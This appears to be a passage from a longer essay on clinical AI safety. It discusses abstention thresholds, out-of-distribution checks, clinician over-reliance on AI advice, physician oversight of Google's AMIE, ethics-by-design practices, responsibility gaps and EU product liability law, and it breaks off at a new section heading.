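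Rudin's modest rule and London's argument conflict only when the opaque model is more accurate. If a readable model is just as accurate, patients lose nothing when it is chosen. London's comparison with aspirin is persuasive only if the validation resembles a drug trial, which records what happens to patients who take the drug. Developers more often compare a model's predictions with existing records, and the asthma rule would have passed that test. A small lead in accuracy on records alone therefore does not justify trusting an opaque model as doctors trust aspirin.

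Developers can also use different kinds of models for different purposes. Training a readable model on the same records can reveal a misleading pattern, as it did in the pneumonia project of the 1990s, even if the hospital eventually uses an opaque model. This takes little effort when the records contain named measurements. For images, a readable model helps only to the extent that someone has already converted them into findings a clinician can check.

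## Limiting harm from correlations that remain

Even when developers choose the data, model and training method carefully, some correlations will remain that nobody has found. Developers can limit the harm to patients by having the system withhold doubtful predictions, refuse inputs and tasks outside its intended use, or send its output to a clinician for review first. These safeguards can work without anyone identifying the correlation, but only if something distinguishes the resulting error from a correct answer, such as a low confidence score, an unusual scan or a clinician's own view of the patient.

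### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model that can abstain has a prediction f(x), a confidence score c(x) and a threshold τ:

give f(x) if c(x) ≥ τ; otherwise abstain

Coverage is the share of patients who get an answer, P(c(x) ≥ τ). The error rate among answered cases is P(f(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ τ), where y is the correct label. Raising the threshold τ lowers coverage and should lower this error rate. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarises the trade-off by the area under the curve of error against coverage, where smaller is better.

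The confidence score usually comes from the model's own probability estimate, which reflects the training records. In the invented hospital's original collection, 97.8% of films without a chest drain show no collapsed lung, and 89.9% of films with a drain do show one. If the developers set the threshold at 95%, the drain model will clear every patient without a drain and abstain on every patient with one.

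| Drain model, 95% threshold (invented figures) | Coverage | Error if it answers every case | Error among answered cases | Collapsed lungs it wrongly clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 91.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 200 |
| Untreated patients | 98.9% | 10.7% | 9.9% | 980 |

Among the untreated patients, the model abstains on 110 films, of which 90 would have been false alarms and 20 show the only collapsed lungs it would have found. It still clears the other 980 patients with collapsed lungs, just as it would without a threshold.

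Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a similar problem in real data. They trained networks on five datasets with known shortcuts, including 156,848 chest X-rays in which chest tubes and other devices often accompany fluid around the lung. As the networks abstained more, average accuracy rose in every dataset. On the X-rays, accuracy in the group where each network did worst sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On portraits where hair colour was correlated with gender, accuracy in the worst group fell steadily, so predictions made with higher confidence in that group were more likely to be wrong.

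The researchers also calculated that the worst group would have done better than it did with the real confidence scores if each network had made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them across patients without regard to group. But abstention improved accuracy in every group when the researchers first trained the networks with Group DRO, which needs labels for the shortcut.

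### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores are also unreliable for inputs unlike anything in the training data, as Varshney and Alemzadeh warned. A network trained on brain scans may return a confident diagnosis for a scan of a knee. Developers therefore need a separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, that estimates how far an input is from the training data and stops the prediction if it is too far.

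*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) illustrates what such a check should catch. Its 21 test sets for a brain MRI system include scans blurred by head movement, striped by faulty radio pulses or altered with added noise, as well as scans of the wrong type. A method's success on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how well it will catch such scans. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 methods on 14 datasets of tissue slides, endoscopy images and MRI scans, and concluded that choosing the top-scoring method from a benchmark of everyday images would probably give worse results on medical ones.

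An ordinary-looking film without a drain would pass this check. Shortcuts can also weaken the check. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) found in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection became much worse as the correlation between irrelevant features and labels in the training data grew stronger. If a network has learned mainly to look for drains, a detector that uses the network's internal values may accept an unfamiliar image because it contains a tube.

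### Enforcing a narrow intended use

Developers can also rule out some uses before the system is used on patients. For a pneumonia network, they might exclude children, portable X-rays, machines that supplied no training images, and any decision to send a patient home. In *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Pardoux and Kerasidou (2025) write that, as far as they are aware, AI systems that support clinical decisions cannot recognise the limits of their own expertise. Someone else therefore has to set those limits.

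Software can enforce limits on which patients and machines an AI is used for if the necessary information comes with the image. Medical image files normally record the type of machine and often the patient's age. A short program can compare these entries with a list of permitted values and return no result if they don't match. This is more dependable than a warning in a manual, which the radiographer may never have read. A list of approved hospitals would have prevented the use of Zech's network in Indiana until someone had tested it there, even if nobody knew about the metal markers. The check depends on accurate records, and it won't detect a change in how an approved hospital uses an approved machine.

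Limits on decisions are harder to enforce, because software cannot control how a doctor uses a score. A risk score meant for planning beds may still lead someone to discharge a patient. Developers can show the score only to the staff who plan beds, or block certain outputs. Pardoux and Kerasidou consider a system that checks each recommendation against clinical guidelines before displaying it. It could stop penicillin being prescribed to a patient who is allergic to it, whatever correlation had produced the recommendation.

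However, they reject strict compliance with guidelines. Guidelines are recommendations, and they don't cover some situations, such as a patient with several illnesses where treating one makes another worse. The software would also need an update whenever a guideline changed, and existing methods for checking compliance cover only a few sections of a guideline at a time. These are good reasons not to force every recommendation to match a guideline, but they are weaker reasons to reject a short list of prohibitions, such as the one on penicillin, that doctors would hardly ever want to override.

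### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

If an error passes all these checks, a clinician may still catch it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch such errors, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

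Each participant first saw two cases without AI and later six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that assigned a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model.

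| AI model | Change in accuracy without heatmap (percentage points) | Change in accuracy with heatmap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a substantial recovery or a slight further loss. The heatmaps did contain signs of the problem. For the model that relied on age, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the bones, work out that the model was responding to age, and discount its prediction.

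Explanations have exposed false correlations when people used them to examine how a model worked in general. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that was found this way to treat a visit from a priest as a strong predictor. A doctor on a ward, however, sees one prediction for one patient and has other work to do. Explanations may add little for that doctor even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw image explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

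### When the model hands the case back

Simulations in which an AI abstains and returns a case to a clinician often assume that the clinician will judge it as if no AI had been involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and 45 cases of respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of the same three diseases, and each disease had a standard treatment. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the second group saw this message.

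| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have given more thought to the diseases that still had a prediction on the screen.

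The researchers decided which predictions to withhold by looking up the correct diagnoses, which no hospital could do. A real system would miss some of its own errors, including those caused by a shortcut. The extra missed treatments were concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools at work (13 points, compared with 2 for those who had), so training might help. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

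### Over-reliance on language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research from aviation, medicine and the military in which people skipped this check more often under heavy mental load. Language models may make this worse because the fluent explanations they give make their advice more believable.

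Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

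In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so physicians may also have been less sure of their answers to the questions with convincing citations. The model was Llama 4 Scout, which is not among the strongest. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but physicians might be less inclined to question them.

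*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials that compared physicians using AI with physicians using conventional resources. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did strikingly well by itself. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in the second or third trial. If physicians reliably kept a model's right answers and corrected its wrong ones, physicians with AI should have done better than AI alone.

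### A physician between the model and the patient

Google's guardrailed version of AMIE, an experimental system for medical conversations, needs a physician's approval before it gives advice (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). A language model interviews the patient by text, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. The model is not allowed to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment. Another program checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply up to three times if it finds any. After the interview, the system drafts a case note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

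The researchers tested the system in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians did not know who or what had conducted each interview.

| Result in 60 scenarios | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
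|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automatic rating) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

In nine out of ten interviews, the software enforced its main restriction, which was to withhold advice from the patient until a physician had seen it. In the rest, some advice reached the patient too early, usually once per interview. Supervising the software took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

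The supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. One reason for the few improvements is that AMIE was usually right. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also say that the study does not replicate normal practice and probably underestimates the clinicians. The study included no planted errors, so it cannot show how many errors from an unforeseen correlation a supervisor would catch.

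The arrangement also limits what the supervisor knows. AMIE's interviews covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, more than those of either group of clinicians. But if the model fails to ask about a symptom, the note the supervisor reads doesn't mention it. The supervisor can ask for a follow-up consultation, but only has reason to if they suspect that something is missing.

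### Is the clinician the safeguard?

Clinicians can catch a model's error even when nobody knows what caused it. A radiologist, for example, can see that a model has missed a collapsed lung without knowing why it did.

Clinicians need evidence about the patient that does not come from the model, and they often have it. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a model that could not distinguish breathing support for long-standing sleep apnoea from breathing support for acute respiratory failure. A clinician would know the reason for the support, and could also disregard a prediction based on a wrongly recorded breathing rate. Written test cases leave out much of this knowledge, so results from them may underestimate what clinicians contribute on a ward.

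However, clinicians can be misled by an AI even when they have the information to correct it. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, the AI used X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details. The clinicians also had the patient's medical history, current medication and examination findings, yet their accuracy still fell by 12 points when the AI was wrong. In Chanda's study, physicians had already written down the right answer in the 48 cases where the model was wrong, but they abandoned it in 17 of them.

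Suppose a radiologist at the invented hospital, working alone, finds 90% of collapsed lungs and so misses 100 of the 1,000 among the untreated patients. The drain model misses 980. If the radiologist read every film independently, they would find 882 of those 980. If they abandoned a third of these correct readings because the model disagreed, 294 more patients would go home with a collapsed lung. Together, the radiologist and the model would miss at least 392, almost four times as many as the radiologist alone.

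Clinicians are an even weaker safeguard when they cannot independently judge the model's answer. An ophthalmologist could not have checked a network's prediction of a patient's sex by looking at the retinal image, and a doctor can rarely tell whether a predicted 12% risk of deterioration should have been 18%. A model that detects what doctors cannot see may be especially valuable, but doctors will also have difficulty noticing its errors.

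The evidence supports treating clinician review as a partial safeguard. It catches some errors, mostly those that clinicians could have recognised unaided, and it can introduce new ones. Developers should therefore not rely on it to make an unsafe model acceptable. A hospital can estimate how much protection its own staff provide by giving them written cases with deliberately wrong predictions, as Jabbour and colleagues did in 2023, and comparing their accuracy with and without the AI. This estimate covers only the kinds of error that the hospital thought to include in the cases.

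## What ethics by design means when a value choice is learned

A clinician who reviews a model's output looks for wrong answers. Some learned correlations produce answers that look defensible one at a time, yet hold patients to different standards. Consider a language model that advises patients whether to see a doctor. Let p be the probability that a patient is seriously ill, M the harm of missing the illness and U the harm of an unneeded visit. On average, advising a visit does less harm than advising against it when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × U, which is the same as

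p > U / (U + M)

Someone who advises a visit whenever the risk is above 10% treats a missed illness as nine times as bad as an unneeded visit. In an invented example, a model learns to advise a visit above 10% for correctly spelt messages, but only above 20% for messages with spelling mistakes. For patients who misspell, it treats a missed illness as only four times as bad as an unneeded visit. Nobody on the team chose that ratio, and no one could detect it from a single answer. A model could also give these patients the same advice because it had learned to estimate a lower risk from misspelt messages.

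Developers also make value choices deliberately, as when the AI Clinician's team made avoiding death the goal of training. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022), citing work by Rosalind McDougall, warns that patients can lose treatment options and a say in their care when a system's design fixes the values. Some patients would accept burdensome side effects for a few more months of life, and others would not. People can object to a deliberate choice because they can read it in the specification, but no document records a choice that the model picked up in training.

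### Four practices with one name

"Ethics by design" usually means turning values into requirements and tasks for developers, but people also use the phrase for three other practices, which deal with learned value choices differently.

*Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "ethics by design" for systems that reason about ethics themselves, which it calls artificial moral agents. Such a system would evaluate the moral consequences of its options before deciding and explain its decision in moral terms. Its programmers might use deontic logic, a formal logic of duties and permissions, perhaps combined with learning. The alternatives are to put a person in charge of the system or to arrange its surroundings so that it cannot go wrong, as on a smart highway where the road controls the cars.

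Dignum and colleagues think learning poses a particular difficulty because an artificial moral agent must be able to explain itself. They also argue that society should demand proof that a machine can reason ethically, though nobody agrees on what would count as proof. In 2018 they did not expect anyone to be able to teach a machine an abstract concept such as dignity in the foreseeable future. Language models now write fluently about dignity, but this does not show that moral reasoning determines their advice. When researchers added stray spaces to patients' messages, the advice of four models, including GPT-4, changed on average.

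The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth propose writing precise social constraints into the algorithm. Gundersen and Bærøe quote from their book *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), which argues that people should not only regulate algorithms from outside but "fix them from the inside". People define a value such as privacy or fairness exactly, and the training program has to satisfy the definition. In the notation used for training, the program looks for the model h that minimises

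(1/m) Σ L(h(x_i), y_i), subject to C(h) ≤ ε

For the message system, C(h) could be the share of messages for which the advice changes when someone adds spelling mistakes. Setting ε to 0.02 would allow the advice to change for up to 2% of them. Kearns and Roth expect trade-offs, and the formula shows why. A tighter limit leaves fewer models to choose from, so the lowest average loss the program can reach on the training data either stays the same or rises. The constraint applies whatever else the model has learned, but it covers only what C measures, so a limit on the effect of spelling mistakes doesn't limit the effect of stray spaces.

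The remaining practice brings ethicists into the development team. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical AI, partly because such systems rely on "hidden or entirely unknown correlations". Ideally, an ethicist would be a full member of the team from the planning stage. If the project can't afford this, an ethicist from elsewhere should join its meetings regularly. Calling one only when developers notice a problem is not enough, because they may miss problems. The paper's example is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who has spent years with a bioengineering institute at Harvard, where she attends laboratory meetings, helps draft research protocols and co-writes papers.

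| Practice | Who or what applies the values | In a system that advises patients by message | After someone discovers an unwanted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical reasoning by the system | The software, while in use | Weighs a missed illness against an unneeded visit | May not help, since the correlation can affect the reasoning too |
| Values turned into tasks | Developers, at every phase | Require equal service for people who misspell, and test for it | Developers withhold the model until it meets the requirement |
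| Constraints in the algorithm | The training program, using a definition that people supply | Limits how often spelling changes the advice | Developers add a constraint and train again |
| Embedded ethics | Ethicists and developers together | Ask who could lose if the advice is wrong | The team discusses whether the correlation is acceptable |

A project can combine these practices. For example, an ethicist may notice that the system could disadvantage people with dyslexia, the developers may write a requirement to prevent this, and the training program may enforce part of that requirement as a constraint.

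### From six values to 63 tasks

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how to turn values into tasks. The European Commission requested it for EU-funded researchers, but it is neither official EU guidance nor mandatory. Dainow and Brey start from six values, which they base on fundamental rights, and derive general requirements from each.

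| Value | Example of a requirement | A possible version for the message system |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human agency | No decisions about fundamental personal matters, such as health, without human oversight and a way to seek redress | Patients can ask a clinician to reconsider the advice |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers build data minimisation into the system | The system stores only what it needs |
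| Fairness | People with different abilities get the same functionality and benefits | Spelling does not change the advice |
| Individual, social and environmental well-being | The system does not unduly reduce anyone's well-being | Missed illnesses stay below an agreed rate |
| Transparency | Users know that they are dealing with an AI system | Each reply states that software wrote it |
| Accountability and oversight | Developers document how they will detect and stop undesirable effects and prevent their return | A named person can switch the system off |

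A team applies the method in five steps:

1. It compares the planned system's objectives with the six values and reconsiders the plan if they conflict.
2. It turns the values into characteristics that this particular system should have.
3. It turns those characteristics into features, procedures and limits.
4. It decides where each of these belongs in its own way of working.
5. It builds the system accordingly, which is most of the work.

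To help with the fourth step, Dainow and Brey divide development into six phases and list 63 tasks across them. Teams can repeat or rearrange the phases, and some tasks won't apply to every system. The next table follows the requirement that people with different abilities should get the same benefit through each phase. The application to spelling is invented.

| Phase | Tasks listed | What the team does about spelling |
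|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Consults a varied group of patients, one of whom has dyslexia and asks whether misspelling will matter |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Adds "spelling does not change the advice" to the plan and names someone to monitor it |
| High-level design | 21 | Plans a test in which clinicians confirm that two versions of a message have the same medical meaning |
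| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Checks whether the training messages include enough from people who misspell, and whether cleaning the data removed them |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Changes the spelling of messages and compares the model's answers |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Repeats the comparison on the finished system and asks patients whether it meets their needs |

The comparison in the fifth phase is a counterfactual evaluation, which changes one feature of the input and keeps the rest the same. Dainow and Brey recommend this method for finding bias in an algorithm. By the end, the team has turned the value of fairness into a result that an outsider could check. The team knew to test spelling because a patient mentioned it at the start. If the model had also learned to respond to stray spaces, the team could have completed every task in the table without noticing.

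### How often clinical projects do this

Few published projects seem to go this far. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 publications on hospital AI that discussed at least one of the World Health Organization's six ethical principles, which largely overlap with the six values above. Only 44 developed a specific clinical application, and the review found that the researchers in those 44 acknowledged the principles but rarely put them into practice.

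| Principle | Development studies that considered it in depth, of 44 |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 21 (48%) |
| Inclusiveness and equity | 16 (36%) |
| Autonomy | 12 (27%) |
| Well-being and safety | 5 (11%) |
| Responsibility and accountability | 3 (7%) |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 0 |

"In depth" is a modest standard. A paper could meet it by reasoning about a principle at length, giving examples or building the principle into its methods. One paper met it with a model of deaths in intensive care that showed how the importance of each feature changed over time. Another only listed explainability among the difficulties of using AI, which the reviewers counted as a brief mention. Nine of the 44 studies contained only brief mentions.

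The reviewers also graded how close each application was to routine use, on a scale from 1 to 9. Of the 44, 31 were at level 4 or below, 12 were at level 5, and one was at level 6, meaning it had been tested in real time but not as part of clinical work. The review therefore can't show what happens with systems that hospitals already use. Manufacturers may also carry out ethical checks that they never publish. But the reviewers included only publications that discussed ethics, so they probably overestimate how much attention clinical AI projects as a whole give it. Their search ended in December 2023, so it missed almost three years of work.

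Publications considered an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after the World Health Organization issued its guidance in 2021, so more guidance did not seem to broaden the discussion. Ihaddouchen and colleagues think that such guidelines are often too abstract for developers, which is a reason to prefer concrete lists of tasks like Dainow and Brey's. But the review did not compare projects that used such lists with those that did not, so it can't show whether the lists help.

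### Can the final test be a formality?

Dainow and Brey expect a team that applies their method rigorously to have prevented ethical problems before the testing phase, which would make the final test little more than a formality. Their expectation is reasonable for features that developers write themselves. If the plan requires every reply to state that software wrote it, a programmer adds the sentence and a colleague checks the code, so the team knows before the final test that the requirement is met.

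The model learns the rule about spelling during training, without any programmer writing it. Training normally takes place in the detailed design and development phase. By then, a team that follows the phases in order has finished 34 of the 63 tasks, including those on objectives, requirements and data. Testing the trained model is therefore the first chance to find out what it learned, and the result is not certain in advance.

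A defender of the method could reply that testing need not wait for the last phase. Dainow and Brey want developers to check the algorithm for bias during development and to update their assessment of ethical risks as they learn more. A team that tests the model after every round of training may well find nothing new at the end. But in that case only the last test is a formality, because the team made its discoveries in the earlier ones. Retraining on new data would also make the previous results out of date. Dainow and Brey acknowledge that a system's ethical characteristics may not be fully apparent until people use it.

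To prepare for learned rules they can't predict, developers can write requirements about outcomes. For example, requiring that two messages with the same medical meaning get the same advice covers spelling, spacing, tone and anything else a model might respond to, while requiring that spelling not change the advice covers only one possible cause. The broader requirement is a better standard, but testers can still check only the variations they think of.

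Outcomes can also be hard to observe before release. The team on the 1990s pneumonia project could have required a death rate of at most 10% among patients sent home because of the score. With the invented death rates used earlier for the asthma rule, 20% of asthma patients sent home would die, so the rule would break this limit even if nobody knew about the rule. But the old records contain few asthma patients who were sent home. A hospital that used the score and waited for the results of 20 such patients would expect four deaths, compared with one if they had received intensive care.

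Dainow and Brey also tell developers to assume that any data are biased, skewed or incomplete until the people who want to use the data show otherwise. A team with X-rays would have to find out who took them, where and at what stage of treatment, and might discover that most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain.

Taken literally, this standard is impossible to meet, since no test can rule out every bias. A team can show only that the data are free of the biases it looked for. A model may still learn a dangerous rule, like the one about asthma, from data that pass this review.

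A third precaution is a stop rule, which states in advance what will prevent or end the system's use. Dainow and Brey consider a system incomplete if it works as intended but fails its ethical requirements. They want developers to treat the failure as seriously as a software bug and keep working until the system meets the requirements. A stop rule suits learned correlations because it applies to a breach whatever its cause. If advice differs between two equivalent messages, the team can withhold the model before finding out why.

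The comparison with a bug fits repairs less well, because retraining may replace one shortcut with another. The team therefore has to repeat all the tests after the repair, including those the previous version passed.

Someone also needs the power to enforce the rule. Dainow and Brey ask organisations to identify people with the authority to enforce their ethical decisions. In a small company, this could be a part-time duty for a senior developer. McLennan and colleagues warn that embedded ethicists may work where others hold most of the power, and that companies may ignore ethical concerns that conflict with profit. They mention Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a case of extreme differences in power. They think regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to prevent "ethics washing", in which a company displays concern for ethics but changes little. They also leave open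 who would pay the ethicists, which matters because an ethicist whose salary depends on a project would find it hard to stop that project.

### If nobody foresaw it, who answers for the harm?

Suppose a system passes every test and a patient still dies because of a correlation nobody had found. One argument is that nobody is responsible, because people answer only for harm they could have foreseen and nobody could have foreseen the correlation. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term associated with Andreas Matthias.

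The premise about foresight resembles a principle that Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have enough control over it and sufficiently understand it and its likely consequences. But this does not excuse someone who lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence. The premise should therefore say that people are responsible for harm they could have foreseen with reasonable care.

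The premise that programmers could not have foreseen the correlations is false in many of the known cases. If a team now pools X-rays from hospitals with different rates of disease and releases a model without checking whether it relies on the hospital of origin, its ignorance is negligent. The team's duty to avoid foreseeable harm includes a duty to look for such correlations.

Developers can't test for every correlation a system might learn, and blaming them for everything they miss would make the word "negligent" meaningless. It is reasonable to expect a more thorough search when the possible harm is greater, and to expect every team to look for the kinds of correlations others have already reported. The tasks that Dainow and Brey list, such as assessing the data for bias and comparing answers to altered inputs, are a useful minimum because an outsider can check whether the team did them.

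A team may search carefully and still miss a harmful correlation. It could not have described that correlation, but it could know that trained models often contain correlations nobody has listed, and it chose to expose patients to that risk when it released the system. If a patient dies because of it, the team may deserve no blame, provided the expected benefit justified the release and the hospital kept watching for harm. The team still owes the family an explanation and other patients a correction. The argument for a responsibility gap mistakenly assumes that anyone who must answer for a harm also deserves blame for it.

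### The clinician's share

Assigning the final decision to a clinician, as many hospitals do, may not settle who is responsible. Gundersen and Bærøe call a version of this approach the ordinary evidence model, in which a doctor should treat a prediction like any other medical evidence and is answerable for using it well. They object that doctors have no direct control over research and development, and can't give patients a proper account of a decision if they don't understand where the evidence came from. After a misdiagnosis, it is also unclear whether to blame the doctor, the hospital that chose the system or the scientists who designed it.

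According to Habli and colleagues, a clinician controls whether to follow a recommendation, and so meets the usual conditions of responsibility for that choice. But the clinician can't change how the system produces the recommendation and may not know what it is based on. For example, the AI Clinician uses only the patient's present state, so it could recommend a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors don't usually make such changes. A doctor can refuse the recommendation but may be unable to tell whether it reflects something important about the patient.

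They describe the result as a dilemma. If clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, the system adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they have even less control and understanding. The first claim seems too pessimistic, because physicians in Chanda's experiment who had already answered alone still became more accurate overall when they saw a language model's answer. The time this takes is a more serious objection, since a busy doctor may skip forming their own opinion first, which is the step that makes the system's advice safe.

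Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for the system's decisions. They want assessments of accountability to include developers and safety engineers, and they call for agreement on how much uncertainty and loss of control is acceptable before anyone uses a system. That agreement would help clinicians, because a doctor's responsibility when following a recommendation within agreed limits differs from their responsibility when using a system whose limits nobody has stated.

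Dignum and colleagues likewise insist that people must remain accountable, even if machines come to reason about ethics. A court can't fine or imprison a computer. The accountable people may be those who designed, programmed, adapted, deployed or used the system.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

The law can require someone to compensate a patient without deciding who is to blame. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, does this for defective products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so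 no court has yet heard a case under them.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. Its recitals, in the version from shortly before signature, add that AI systems are software and that their providers count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts applying this test must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The general test also covers whatever a model learned before release, even if its parameters stay fixed afterwards.

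An unforeseen correlation can be very hard for a patient to prove. The directive therefore lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions.

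The most important rule here is the defence for undiscoverable defects, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, it doesn't matter what the manufacturer's own team knew. Suppose a company sells the drain model, and a patient goes home with a collapsed lung that the model missed. The defence would probably fail even if the company had never thought of drains, because researchers published the problem in 2019 and a test on untreated patients would have revealed the poor results. The defence would have had a better chance if the defect had depended on a network's ability to tell a patient's sex from the retina and the company had sold the product before anyone knew this was possible.

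The period that counts for this defence can extend beyond the sale to include the time when the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control in this sense while it can still supply updates. The wording suggests that a company could lose the defence if a new test made the defect discoverable during that time, though courts will have to decide how this works.

Manufacturers have another defence if a defect probably arose after release, but the directive removes it if the cause was software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. A company therefore could not avoid liability by showing that its own update introduced the harmful correlation. Makers of AI systems can still use the defence for undiscoverable defects.

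A manufacturer also remains fully liable to a patient injured by a defect when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage, such as a doctor's failure to catch the error. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the cost from others. Someone who builds a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that develops its own model may face the same liability.

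These rules answer the responsibility gap argument only as it concerns compensation. A company may have to pay for a defect even if it searched carefully and nobody would blame it. It has little to gain from not searching, because its ignorance is no defence if others could have discovered the defect.

The directive is less useful against learned value choices. It covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. According to the recitals, discrimination does not by itself create liability under the directive, though patients may have claims under other laws. If a patient misspells a message and dies of an illness the system dismissed, the death counts as damage under the directive. But if the system regularly gives worse advice to patients who misspell messages, and nobody can show that a particular patient was injured,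 those patients have no claim under the directive.

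## Correlations with race, sex and cost as a test of ethics by design

Patients may never find out that they get less care than others who are equally ill. In one well-documented case, researchers found such a disparity in a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help.

### A score that predicted cost

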